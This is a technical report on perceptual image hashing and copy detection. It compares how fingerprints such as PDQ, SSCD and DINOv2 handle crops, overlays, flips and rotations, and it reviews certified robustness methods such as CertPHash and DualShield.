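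Overlays were the hardest edits for every method. In one test, the researchers shrank the picture to half size and placed it on another photograph. The challenge winner ranked the right original first for 58 per cent of these copies, DINOv2 for 21 per cent at best, and the hand-designed hashes for none. When the researchers put the picture into a template that looked like a screenshot, the best method found 18 per cent of the originals and the hand-designed hashes found none.

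After a crop, everything left in the picture still comes from the original. But when the original is pasted at half size into another photograph, it fills only a quarter of the frame. The network has to describe both pictures in one embedding, without any information about which one is registered. Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD on some mixed pictures for this reason, but they acknowledge that matching with a single embedding is difficult when the copy fills only a small part of a larger picture. They suggest comparing local details instead.

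The fingerprints worked much better on edits inside the frame. The researchers altered a region covering between 1 and 25 per cent of the picture, for example by pasting in part of another photograph or painting over an object. They then compressed, shrank or slightly cropped some of the copies. SSCD ranked the right original first for 97.9 per cent of the 6,000 edited pictures, compared with 93.4 per cent for DINOv2-S and 74.6 per cent for PDQ.

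Heavier alterations lowered the similarity scores well before they lowered the original's ranking. At a threshold that let 1 per cent of unregistered queries match, SSCD detected 99 per cent of the copies with the smallest alterations but only 33 per cent of those in which a quarter of the picture had changed. Whether a system should match such heavily altered pictures depends on its purpose, but when it misses one, it has usually found the original and scored it below the threshold.

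Lu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, argue that contrastive training on whole pictures struggles with complicated edits because the network never learns which details in the copy and the original correspond. The training software makes the edited copies itself, so it can track where each pixel went. Lu and colleagues use these positions to train the network to match patches as well as whole pictures. This addresses the weakness that the overlay tests exposed, but the benchmark did not include their method.

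### Near-copies move the thresholds

The detection rates depend more on the registry than on the fingerprint. Amazon's catalogue contains many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones or the same ring with a different stone. If near-copies count as unrelated products, every match between them is a false match, and the thresholds must be much stricter to exclude those matches.

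The researchers therefore removed near-copies before the main test. They compared the unedited photographs using PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2-B, and treated a pair as near-copies if the two were similar enough by any one of these measures. They also repeated the test requiring similarity by two of the three measures, and again without removing anything.

| Fingerprint | Detected, one method enough to remove a pair | Detected, two methods needed | Detected, nothing removed |
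|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |

With nothing removed, the advantage of the learned fingerprints disappeared. All four detected about a fifth of the copies, although their Recall@1 barely changed.

When two methods had to agree before a pair of photographs was removed, SSCD lost 20 points and fell behind DINOv2-B, which casts some doubt on its position in the main results. The main rule removed every pair that SSCD scored as very similar, including any it scored wrongly, before the researchers measured how often SSCD matched the wrong pictures. PDQ and DINOv2-B had the same kind of advantage, but the challenge winner did not, because the rule never used its scores. The winner still came first under both rules, so its lead over the other three is more secure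 than SSCD's position.

The researchers set their rule before scoring, and many of the removed pairs were probably near-copies that no fingerprint should be expected to tell apart. Learned fingerprints do match such pairs more often than hand-designed ones. In 216 tests with recoloured or otherwise reworked versions of a registered photograph, the learned fingerprints SSCD and DINOv2-S matched 139 and 96, while the hand-designed PDQ and pHash matched 31 and 3. These matches would be correct in a search for reused artwork but false in a search for the exact registered photograph.

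The networks rarely matched separate photographs of the same product by mistake. SSCD had the highest rate of these wrong matches, 0.7 per cent, at the threshold that let 1 per cent of unregistered queries match. Training therefore seems to make these networks tolerant of reworked versions of one photograph, but rarely of a second photograph of the same object.

### Testing on familiar edits

The researchers repeated the test on part of the 2021 challenge's data, with 6,000 queries and a registry of 25,000 pictures. The table shows micro average precision, again on a scale of 0 to 100.

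| Fingerprint | Product photographs | Challenge pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge winner | 81.5 | 91.7 |
| SSCD | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| DINOv2-B | 70.3 | 46.0 |
| PDQ | 52.0 | 29.5 |
| DINOHash | 53.3 | 21.2 |

The ranking is almost the same, but the gaps are very different. The winner led DINOv2-B by 11 points on product photographs and by 46 on the challenge pictures. The researchers point out that the edits in the challenge's queries came from the same software library that the winner and SSCD used in training. Both models had also trained on pictures from the challenge's collection. Published results on the challenge therefore exaggerate how much specialised training helps with other pictures and edits.

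DINOHash scored below PDQ on the challenge pictures too, so its weakness in the main test can't be due only to the white backgrounds and repeated designs of a product catalogue.

The product test is a fairer comparison but not a completely independent one, because its added text, emoji, captions, screenshots and photo overlays follow the same library. Product photographs also make some parts of the task easier and others harder than everyday pictures would, so 75.5 per cent does not reliably predict the result for a registry of family snapshots or news photographs. The advantage on crops is much less open to the objection that the edits were familiar. DINOv2 has the same advantage without having trained on the challenge's data, and the gap between 91 or 98 per cent and zero is too large for familiarity to explain.

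## Can a system cancel the edit before or during matching?

Besides training on edited copies, a system can undo an edit before it computes the fingerprint, or compare several versions of a picture and keep the best match. This works very well for mirror flips and quarter turns, because a picture has only eight such versions and a program can try them all. A tilt can have any angle, and a crop any size and position, so a program can't try every version. It has to identify the edit or match pictures in a way that doesn't depend on it, and both approaches have proved computationally demanding or unreliable.

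### Comparing all eight orientations

Combining quarter turns and mirror flips gives eight versions of a picture, called its dihedral variants. If a system hashes all eight versions of a query, one will have the same orientation as the stored original. With PDQ this takes little extra work, because all eight hashes can be computed from one cosine transform.

Take a single row of N pixels with brightness values x₀, x₁ and so on. The transform measures the strength of wave pattern k in the row as:

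X(k) = the sum over all n of xₙ × cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2N)

Mirroring the row moves the pixel at position n to position N − 1 − n. This changes the angle inside the cosine from some value a to πk − a. The cosine of πk − a equals cos a when k is even and −cos a when k is odd, so:

X(k) after mirroring = (−1)ᵏ × X(k)

For example, a row of four pixels with the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 has a strength of about 9.5 for k = 1 and 1.4 for k = 2. The mirrored row 1, 3, 6, 10 has strengths of −9.5 and 1.4.

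Each pattern in a whole picture has a vertical frequency u, a horizontal frequency v and a strength F(u, v). Mirroring the picture from left to right reverses the sign of F(u, v) wherever v is odd, and mirroring it from top to bottom reverses the sign wherever u is odd. Transposing the picture, or flipping it across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, swaps the two frequencies. A quarter turn is a transposition followed by a mirror flip.

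| Version of the picture | Strength of pattern (u, v) |
|---|---|
| Original | F(u, v) |
| Mirrored left to right | (−1)ᵛ F(u, v) |
| Mirrored top to bottom | (−1)ᵘ F(u, v) |
| Half turn | (−1)ᵘ⁺ᵛ F(u, v) |
| Transposed | F(v, u) |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (−1)ᵛ F(v, u) |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (−1)ᵘ F(v, u) |
| Flipped along the other diagonal | (−1)ᵘ⁺ᵛ F(v, u) |

The program makes these changes before it turns the strengths into bits. The documentation of *pdqhash 0.1.1*, an independent version of PDQ written in the Rust programming language, describes the same shortcut.

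In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, comparing all eight versions raised PDQ's detection rate from 49.5 to 54.6 per cent. The gain was limited because only two of the 36 copies of each test picture, the mirrored one and the one with a quarter turn, could benefit. These made up 5.6 per cent of the queries, so a gain of 5.1 points is close to the maximum. The method can't help with a 15-degree rotation because none of the eight versions undoes it.

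Making eight comparisons also raises the chance of a false match. If each comparison matches an unrelated picture with probability p, the chance that at least one does is at most 8p, whether or not the comparisons are independent. For PDQ, with its recommended threshold of 30 differing bits, the coin-flip estimate rises from about one in 10³⁸ to at most eight in 10³⁸. Lowering the threshold to 29 bits would reduce the estimate by a factor of about 7.6, almost cancelling the increase.

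PDQ hashes are fairly close to random strings of bits. McKeown and Buchanan applied each of seven kinds of edit to unrelated pictures, and the closest pair given the same edit still differed in 52 bits. The benchmark gives more direct evidence. It used a separate threshold for the eight-way comparison to keep the rate of false matches the same, so the gain of 5.1 points already accounts for any matches lost to the stricter threshold.

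Learned fingerprints have no such shortcut, so a system has to run the network on all eight versions. For SSCD on the benchmark's graphics processor, that would take about 22 milliseconds per picture instead of 2.7. A system that requires exact matches could store eight hashes per registered picture, but a mirrored copy would still be missed if compression had also changed even one bit of its hash.

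Steinebach suggests that PhotoDNA's users rotate either the picture or the hash. If his account of the design is right, rotating the hash should be simple because the 36 overlapping squares sit symmetrically in the 26 × 26 grid. Mirroring a picture should therefore only rearrange the 144 numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

### Finding mirrored copies from stored hashes alone

Sometimes a service has only the hashes, not the images. McKeown developed a distance measure for this case, based on how mirroring changes PDQ's bits in alternating stripes. The program arranges each hash as a square grid and measures four distances between the two hashes, using only the even rows, only the odd rows, only the even columns and only the odd columns. It then averages the smaller row distance and the smaller column distance.

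This almost perfectly separated mirrored copies from unrelated pictures. The area under the curve rose from 0.515 to 1.000 for PDQ and from 0.496 to 0.987 for pHash. With a 15-degree rotation, PDQ improved only from 0.502 to 0.532. NeuralHash did slightly worse than before on both edits, as expected for a hash without a striped pattern.

A service using the new distance would need a higher threshold. In the PDQ hash of a mirrored copy, one set of columns agrees almost completely with the original, but each row still has about half its bits wrong, so the new distance should be about 0.25. That is easy to tell apart from the average of about 0.45 for unrelated pictures, but it is more than twice PDQ's usual limit of 0.12. Computing the new distance also takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary comparison, after optimisation. When the query picture is available, computing its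 eight hashes is the better option.

### Trimming borders and choosing a standard orientation

Normalisation puts every picture into a standard form before hashing. If the original and the copy end up in the same form, an ordinary comparison will match them. Steinebach, Berwanger and Liu (2023), in *Image Hashing Robust Against Cropping and Rotation*, used a hash that first mirrors each picture so that its brightest quarter is at the top left. A mirrored copy then gets the same hash without any extra comparisons. But after a quarter turn, the picture may end up transposed. And if two quarters are almost equally bright, a slight edit can change which is brightest, so that the whole copy is mirrored differently from the original.

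Border trimming has the same weakness. The ISCC Image-Code, part of an open international standard for identifying media, removes uniform borders, shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels and applies a cosine transform. In the benchmark, it was the only hand-designed hash that survived 25 per cent padding, ranking the right original first every time. But trimming can't restore what a crop has removed, and the code found only 12 per cent of the originals when a crop kept 70 per cent of each side.

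The benchmark also tested an invisible watermark, a faint pattern that carries an identifier. Adding it pushed 62.0 per cent of the ISCC codes past their matching threshold, compared with 0.3 per cent of PDQ hashes. The researchers attribute the ISCC result to the trimming step. A product photograph often has a plain white background, which the program removes as a border. The watermark makes the white slightly uneven, so the program trims a different area and stretches the rest of the picture differently.

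The ISCC code detected 19 per cent of the edited copies when the registry held codes made before watermarking, compared with 47 per cent when it held codes of the watermarked pictures. A publisher can avoid this loss by hashing the version it publishes, but it has less control over faint changes that other people make later. After noise was added, the ISCC code found 52 per cent of the originals and PDQ found all of them. The researchers link that weakness to the ISCC code's coarse grey picture rather than to trimming.

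The system also has to normalise the query image and the database images in the same way. McKeown points out that adding this step to an existing system means rebuilding the hash databases. That can be difficult when organisations share hashes without the pictures, because only those that still hold the originals can compute new hashes.

### Turning objects to a standard angle

To undo a tilt, a system needs something in the picture that shows the angle. Steinebach and colleagues used the objects in the picture. A neural network called BlendMask finds people, cars and other things it has learned to recognise, and outlines each one. The program discards anything smaller than 50 × 50 pixels. It then fits an ellipse to each remaining object, rotates the object until the ellipse's long axis is vertical, and computes a separate 256-bit hash for it.

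An ellipse looks the same after a half turn, so its long axis doesn't show which end was up. The hash's mirroring step should usually correct this. A round object is harder because its ellipse has no clear long axis, so a small edit can change the chosen angle.

Hashing objects separately also helps with cropping, since one surviving object can be enough to identify the picture. But a landscape or a page of text may contain no objects the network recognises.

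The researchers rotated 1,000 pictures and compared two versions of the method. One kept the background around each object, and the other replaced it with white.

| Rotation | Found with background kept | Found with background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 810 | 821 |
| −10 degrees | 833 | 836 |
| 20 degrees | 939 | 768 |
| −20 degrees | 950 | 791 |

These are good results for a block hash, which normally fails on rotation. Oddly, the version with the background did better at 20 degrees than at 10, and the study doesn't explain why. The study tested only two sizes of rotation, so the figures don't show how the method behaves at other angles.

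Removing the background produced false matches for 19.6 per cent of the pictures that should not have matched. The researchers suspect that little remained in the hash except the object's outline, and many outlines look alike. Keeping the background reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent, apparently one false match among 1,000 pictures. That is still high for a large registry. If a thousand queries against a thousand stored pictures produced one false match, then at the same rate each query against a million pictures would produce about one.

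The extra steps also make the method less reliable on easy edits. With the background removed, it found only 93.3 per cent of copies that had been scaled but not otherwise edited, because the network sometimes outlined objects differently or missed them. The researchers therefore suggest also storing a hash of the whole picture.

Processing took 126 milliseconds per picture with the background and 145 without it. The researchers estimate that a million pictures would need 580 megabytes, compared with 32 megabytes for one 256-bit hash each. The 580 megabytes is manageable and far less than local features would need.

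### Features that ignore rotation

Farid's average colour stays the same after a quarter turn because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Ring-based hashes keep somewhat more information by dividing the picture into rings around its centre and recording statistics for each, such as the average brightness. Rotation moves pixels around within their rings, so the statistics should hardly change.

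In a small test by Biswas and Blanco-Medina, however, a ring-based hash agreed with the original after rotation only slightly better than pHash did, scoring 0.296 compared with 0.277, where 1 is perfect agreement. Black corners or an enlarged canvas could explain this, since both change what falls into each ring, but the study doesn't give the rotation angles or describe how the empty corners were filled.

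F-DNS, a hash that the researchers helped develop, scored 0.936 on the same test. This suggests that a hand-designed hash can survive rotation, but the researchers tested only 35 pictures. They also didn't report how closely the hashes of unrelated pictures agreed, which matters because a hash that gives every picture nearly the same code would also score well.

Any feature that discards positions risks giving different pictures the same code. For example, if a hash uses the average of each concentric ring in an image, moving an object from the top of a ring to the bottom doesn't change that average. A crop also changes the size of the rings, and an off-centre crop moves their centre.

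Other hashes use moments, which are sums of brightness weighted by position. Certain combinations of moments stay the same when the picture is rotated, and ColorMoment, a hash in the OpenCV image-processing library, stores 42 of them. In the benchmark, it ranked the right original first for 28.1 per cent of the copies, the lowest share of all 21 image fingerprints, and detected no copies at either limit on false matches. The test covered many edits besides rotation, but it shows that tolerating rotation isn't enough to make a hash useful.

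A neural network can ignore quarter turns and flips without losing so much detail. The simplest way is to run it on all eight turned and flipped versions of a picture and average the embeddings. A quarter turn only changes the order of the eight versions, so the average stays the same. This takes eight runs but no extra storage. Averaging may still blur differences between pictures that comparing the eight versions separately would preserve.

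A network that applies every filter in four orientations can get the same result for quarter turns in a single run. The four-orientation network in *REViT* classified tissue images more accurately than an ordinary one, but classification doesn't test whether a network can distinguish a rotated copy from a similar picture. None of the benchmark's 21 image fingerprints had this design. The symmetry is exact only for quarter turns, so it gives no guarantee for a 15-degree tilt.

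Another option is to train a network to estimate how far a picture is from upright, then straighten the picture before hashing it. The estimate can be wrong as long as the original and the copy end up at the same angle. A tolerant matching rule could handle an error of a degree or so, but a rule that requires exact matches usually could not. The benchmark did not test orientation correction either, so its results don't show how well this would work on real copies.

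### Storing regions and matching local details

A registry could also store hashes of parts of each picture, so that a cropped copy matches the corresponding part. It would need many hashes because PDQ tolerates little misalignment. Trimming 5 per cent from each side changes about a third of the hash's bits. Storing every region that keeps between 50 and 100 per cent of each side, in steps of 2 per cent for both size and position, would take about 6,200 hashes per picture, or nearly 200 gigabytes for a million pictures. Each query would also have up to 6,200 times as many chances of a false match.

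Dividing each picture into a fixed grid takes much less space, but the hashes of small tiles are unreliable. The benchmark's researchers computed PDQ hashes for an 8 × 8 grid of tiles to find which part of a copy someone had altered. Compression alone changed the tile hashes so much that the method located almost none of the edits correctly. Many tiles in a product photograph are probably plain white, so faint compression noise determines their hash bits.

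Methods based on local features, such as the widely used SIFT, do not rely on a fixed grid. SIFT finds hundreds of distinctive points in a picture, such as corners and spots, and describes the area around each one with 128 numbers. These numbers are measured relative to the point's own size and direction, so they stay similar when the picture is rotated or resized. Cropping removes some of the points but leaves the rest.

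A second step checks whether the matching points are consistent with each other. A procedure called RANSAC picks a few pairs of matching points at random, works out the shift, rotation and change of size that would explain them, and counts how many other pairs fit the same explanation. After many attempts, it keeps the explanation that fits the most pairs. A true copy should have many more pairs that fit than an image whose points match by accident.

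Storing image features takes far more space than storing a hash. According to Steinebach and colleagues, SIFT features for a million pictures take up 250 gigabytes, and features from SURF, a faster alternative, take up 129 gigabytes. A service that can keep the original pictures could instead compute the features when it needs them.

### Why a geometric check did not improve detection

The benchmark tested local features as a second stage. The system first used DINOv2-S to find the most similar registered picture, then compared it with the query using SIFT and RANSAC. It accepted the match only if the fingerprint passed its threshold and enough points agreed. The table shows the share of edited copies each rule detected and the number of false matches among 26,820 queries from unregistered pictures.

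| Fingerprint threshold | Points that had to agree | Copies detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No check | 61.2% | 180 |
| Slightly looser | 9 | 60.9% | 124 |
| Slightly looser | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| Slightly looser | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| Much looser | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| Much looser | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows. The researchers chose 9 points because it was the smallest number that kept false matches on the calibration pictures no higher than without the check. With this setting, the system detected 60.9 per cent of copies, compared with 61.2 per cent for the fingerprint alone. On the new queries, the check reduced false matches by about a third but did not help the system find more copies.

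Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies. Two phone cases with the same artwork have the same distinctive points in the same arrangement, so they pass a geometric check just as a true copy would. The check confirms only that two pictures share content. To remove every false match on the calibration pictures, the researchers had to require 278 agreeing points, and most edited copies no longer had that many.

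Near-copies limit how far the system can loosen its threshold. At the much looser threshold of 12 agreeing points, it detected 79.3 per cent of the copies but also matched 16 per cent of the unregistered queries. A registry with few near-copies might gain more from the check, although the benchmark did not test one.

The check is also limited to confirming pictures that the first stage has already found. For most pictures pasted at half size onto another photograph, DINOv2 ranked a different picture first, so SIFT compared the query with the wrong one. Searching the whole registry by local features could avoid this, but would need much more storage.

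### What each defence covers and costs

| Defence | Edits it covers | Computation | Storage | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight versions of the query | Mirror flips, quarter and half turns | One transform for PDQ, eight runs for a network; eight comparisons | No increase | At most eight times as many at the same threshold |
| McKeown's distance measure | Mirror flips, with PDQ and pHash | About 1.5 times the comparison time | No increase | Needs a new threshold; unrelated pictures score closer together |
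| Border trimming | Plain frames and padding | Small | No increase | Not measured separately |
| Turning objects to a standard angle | Tilts of 10 and 20 degrees; crops that leave an object intact | 126–145 ms per picture | About 580 MB per million pictures | 0.1% of queries with the background, 19.6% without, on a small test |
| Rings and moments | Rotation in theory, with mixed results | Small | 168 bytes per picture for ColorMoment | ColorMoment detected nothing at the benchmark's limits |
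| Averaging a network over eight versions | Mirror flips, quarter and half turns | Eight runs | No increase | Not measured in the benchmark |
| Fixed regions | Crops | Thousands of comparisons per stored picture | Nearly 200 GB per million pictures in the PDQ example | Up to 6,200 times as many in the same example |
| SIFT check after a fingerprint search | Crops and rotations, if the search finds the original | Point matching for each candidate | Original pictures, or about 250 GB of features per million | Fell from 180 to 124 in 26,820 queries, with no gain in detection |

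## Can robustness to edits be guaranteed?

A test shows only how a system handled the edits that somebody tried, while a certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every edit within a stated limit. Two systems, CertPHash (2025) and DualShield (August 2026), offer such proofs for image hashes. Both sets of proofs apply only up to a limit on how much the pixel values change, and even a slight rotation or crop usually goes far beyond it. Certificates against rotation exist for image classifiers, but image matching needs a different and harder proof.

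### What a certificate proves

Suppose a query picture q matches a registered picture r, and write δ for the list of changes that an edit makes to q's pixel values. A certificate with radius R states:

q + δ still matches r, for every δ smaller than R

There are two common ways to measure the size of δ. The first is the largest change to any single value. The second, the Euclidean size, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 100 values change by 0.01 each, the size is 0.01 by the first measure and 0.1 by the second.

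The statement covers optimised edits as well as accidental ones, because it doesn't depend on how anyone found δ. But it doesn't cover false matches, so it is of little use without a measured rate of them.

### CertPHash

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ in a way that makes such proofs possible. To check a picture, their program sends a range of values for each pixel through the network instead of a single value.

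For example, suppose a tiny network takes one pixel value x, computes a = 2x and b = x, and outputs 3a − b. For x = 0.5, the output is 2.5. If the pixel may change by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The output must lie between 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8 and 3 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 3.2, so it can differ from 2.5 by at most 0.7. If the matching threshold is 0.8, the edited image is certain to still match the original.

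The true limit is only 0.5, because the output always equals 5x. The program overestimates it by treating a and b as independent. In a deep network, this overestimate grows from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. CertPHash therefore trains the network to keep the ranges narrow, and adds a separate penalty if the hashes of different pictures could come too close.

Yang and colleagues used a program to check whether 10,000 photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, would still match if each colour value changed by up to 8 levels out of 255. For a network trained with certified bounds, the program proved that all of them would. For a network trained on optimised edits without those bounds, it could prove this for only 0.01 per cent. Training with the bounds takes about five times as long as ordinary training, but computing a hash takes no longer.

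The system also offers a guarantee against false matches, with a success rate of 95 per cent. That figure is for a small four-layer network on handwritten digits, because the calculation is too demanding for larger networks.

Yang and colleagues tested the network on rotated and cropped images but did not certify its robustness to these edits. The area under the curve stayed above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees, largely because the training data included random rotations, crops and flips. When they left those edits out of training, the network recognised far fewer of the geometrically edited copies.

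The certified networks did worse on false matches in later tests. At a threshold of 20 per cent, the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9 per cent of unrelated pairs in the test by Sun and colleagues, and the PDQ version, C-PDQ, matched all of them. A likely reason is that their bits are split less evenly between 0 and 1. *RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, whose team overlaps with DualShield's, measured this split over 1,000 photographs on a scale from 0 (the same value every time) to 1 (an even split). PDQ scored 1.00, and CertPHash's version of it scored 0.43 to 0.50.

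If all the bits were equally lopsided, a score of 0.50 would mean that each bit had the same value in about 89 per cent of pictures. Two unrelated pictures would then differ on average in only about 20 per cent of their bits, or about 16 per cent at a score of 0.43, so an average unrelated pair would be close enough to match.

### DualShield

DualShield adds a certificate to an existing hash without retraining its network. In the first step, hardening, a program makes 200 rounds of small adjustments to a picture, changing no colour value by more than 16 grey levels, so that copies will match it more reliably. The owner then publishes and registers the adjusted picture, so hardening can't help with pictures already in circulation.

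The second step happens when somebody uploads a query. The system adds random noise to both the query and the registered picture, compares their hashes, and repeats this with fresh noise. The majority answer decides. Sun and colleagues used 100 comparisons to find the majority and another 5,000 to estimate its size. From the second set, the program calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that agree with the majority. The calculation has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting p too high. The certified radius, in Euclidean size, is:

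R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, 0.10 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left.

| p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.977 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9986 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The formula comes from a worst case. The noisy versions of a picture form a cloud around it, and a share p of the cloud lies in the region where the hashes match. An edit shifts the whole cloud, and does the most damage if the matching region has a flat edge and the shift is straight towards it. Even then, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the cloud still matches after a shift of size d. This bound falls to one half, where the majority could change, when d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

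Seven of the eight hashes in the study had an average radius of 0.2993, and NeuralHash had 0.2987. This agreement is little evidence about the hashes, because 0.2993 is the highest radius R that 5,000 comparisons can give. R reaches that value when all the comparisons match, which makes p 0.9986. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum only to about 0.36.

Certifying one pair takes 5,100 comparisons, each between two noisy pictures. SSCD needed 2.7 milliseconds per picture in the 2026 benchmark, and at that speed certifying a pair would take about 28 seconds. The system also needs the registered picture or thousands of hashes of noisy versions of it.

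### Why a one-degree turn falls outside the certificate

Sun and colleagues resized all pictures to 512 × 512 pixels, which gives 786,432 colour values per picture. A radius of 0.3 spread evenly over these values allows each to change by about 0.0003, or 0.09 of a grey level. Picture files normally store whole grey levels, and changing just 5,800 of the values by one level each would use up the whole radius.

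Rotation changes pixel values far more. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, turning it by one degree tilts the dividing line, which moves about 4.5 pixels at the top and bottom edges. The line sweeps over two thin triangles containing about 1,140 pixels in total, and all three colour values of each pixel switch between 0 and 1. The Euclidean size of this edit is the square root of about 3,430, or 59, nearly 200 times the certified radius.

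CertPHash's limit of 8 grey levels is higher, but the same rotation exceeds it too. In a 64 × 64 version of the picture, some pixels beside the dividing line would change by about 140 levels.

Sun and colleagues state that their certificate doesn't cover geometric or tonal edits, and they list this extension as future work. The certificate doesn't even cover the mildest random noise in their tests, which has a size of about 9. The protected hashes still matched every copy with that noise, so the system tolerates much more than the certificate guarantees. DualShield also reduced the average success rate of optimised edits from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent in tests where the attacker knew the whole system. Those edits were over a hundred times larger than the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't guarantee this result either.

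### What the protection costs under ordinary edits

Making a hash resist optimised edits can make it worse at handling benign ones. The table gives the share of missed matches before and after adding DualShield. The starting figures are low because they cover only the mildest edits, judged by a tolerant matching rule. HybridHash is another learned hash, and C-PDNA is CertPHash's imitation of PhotoDNA.

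| Hash | Average of seven edits | Crop to 90% of each side | Rotation by 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.5% → 23.6% | 2.0% → 79.3% | 1.3% → 69.0% |
| NeuralHash | 0.0% → 7.7% | 0.0% → 26.7% | 0.0% → 14.2% |
| DINOHash | 0.5% → 2.8% | 1.3% → 6.4% | 2.0% → 11.9% |
| HybridHash | 0.0% → 0.5% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| C-PDNA | 0.8% → 0.3% | 0.7% → 1.3% | 4.7% → 0.7% |

With DualShield, SSCD missed most of the cropped and rotated copies but none of those with changed brightness, contrast, noise or compression, a difference the averages don't show.

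Voting accounts for part of this. With voting alone, SSCD missed 35.0 per cent of the cropped copies and 31.7 per cent of the rotated ones. The noise probably flips some bits, so the edit can flip fewer before the copy is missed. Adding hardening roughly doubled SSCD's misses on these two edits but reduced NeuralHash's misses on rotation from 21.8 to 14.2 per cent. For some networks, the pattern that hardening adds to a picture may work only if the edit doesn't move it.

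These percentages are rough. The study edited 150 pictures, but several of the published rates don't correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 150, so some pictures were apparently left out of the count.

Hardening also alters some pictures visibly. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the adjusted pictures averaged 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.99 for CertPHash's version of PDQ. Sun and colleagues suggest weaker hardening where appearance matters, though this gives less protection.

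There is a theoretical reason to expect some conflict between robustness to different kinds of edit. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied a simple artificial task in which a classifier can use one strong clue at a fixed position or many weak clues spread over the picture. Small changes to every pixel can overwhelm the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the weak clues fails on noise. A slight shift or rotation can move the strong clue to an unexpected place but leaves the weak clues, taken together, as they were, so a classifier that relies on the strong clue fails on shifts. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do much better than guessing on average against both kinds of edit in this task.

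Real pictures contain many more kinds of clue, and the measured conflict was milder. In experiments with digits and small photographs, training against both kinds of edit usually raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against one.

The results for HybridHash and C-PDNA also suggest that hashes can avoid the conflict. Another example is RD-PHash, which mixes PDQ's 256 wave strengths into 256 new combinations before turning them into bits, so fewer values lie close to the dividing line. Jiang and colleagues found that optimised edits then flipped up to 71 per cent fewer bits, and that the hash separated cropped and rotated copies from other pictures better than before. However, RD-PHash has no certificate.

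### Certificates against rotation for image classifiers

Rotation changes many pixels, but the angle is its only setting. Researchers have used this to prove that a classifier gives the right answer at every angle within a range. Such proofs go further than training on rotated pictures. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that this training gave classifiers only a little protection.

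One method cuts the range of angles into thin slices. For each slice, a program calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the picture turns, then sends those bounds through the network, much as CertPHash does. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, used this method to check 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The classifier labelled 74 of the upright photographs correctly, and the program proved that 65 would keep the right label at every angle up to 10 degrees either way. The check took as little as 1.9 seconds per picture, compared with about 40 minutes for the earlier method it improves on.

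Larger pictures are harder to certify. For 64 × 64 photographs from another collection, the program needed slices of 0.02 degrees and could certify only 18 of 100 pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way. Results also depend on the network. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), a verifier certified 69 per cent of cases for a CIFAR-10 network when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, but none for networks that recognise traffic signs, where many calculations ran out of time. Special training can help. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to build this kind of proof into training.

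Another method takes a vote like DualShield's, but over randomly turned copies instead of noisy ones. If σ is in degrees, the radius formula gives a certified angle. With σ = 10 degrees and p = 0.9986, the radius would be 30 degrees. But two turns of 10 degrees don't give exactly the same pixels as one turn of 20, because the software recalculates the pixels each time, so the proof must also bound this error. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) did this in *TSS* and certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports 50 per cent for the same range on a version of ImageNet with far fewer categories.

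### What a proof for matching would need

For a classifier, the proof has to show that the right label keeps the highest score, while for a hash it has to show that every rotated copy stays within the matching threshold of the stored hash. With NeuralHash, a program could calculate the range of each of the 96 dot products over a small interval of angles. A bit can differ from the stored one only if the range of its dot product extends to the other side of zero. If at most 19 bits can differ in each interval, every copy rotated by an angle in those intervals matches under a rule that allows 19 differing bits.

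Robustness to an edit can be proved only where the hash tolerates that edit. Rotating a picture by one degree changes few enough bits of its NeuralHash that robustness over a narrow range of angles might be provable for many pictures. Rotating it by 32 degrees changes well over 19 bits on average, so there is usually no robustness to prove. Requiring identical hashes would rule out nearly all proofs, because almost every picture has a bit that is close to flipping.

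NeuralHash's input is also about 127 times as large as that of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A service could do the computation in advance, once for each registered picture, but even at 1.9 seconds each, the time for the smallest photographs, a million pictures would take one processor 22 days.

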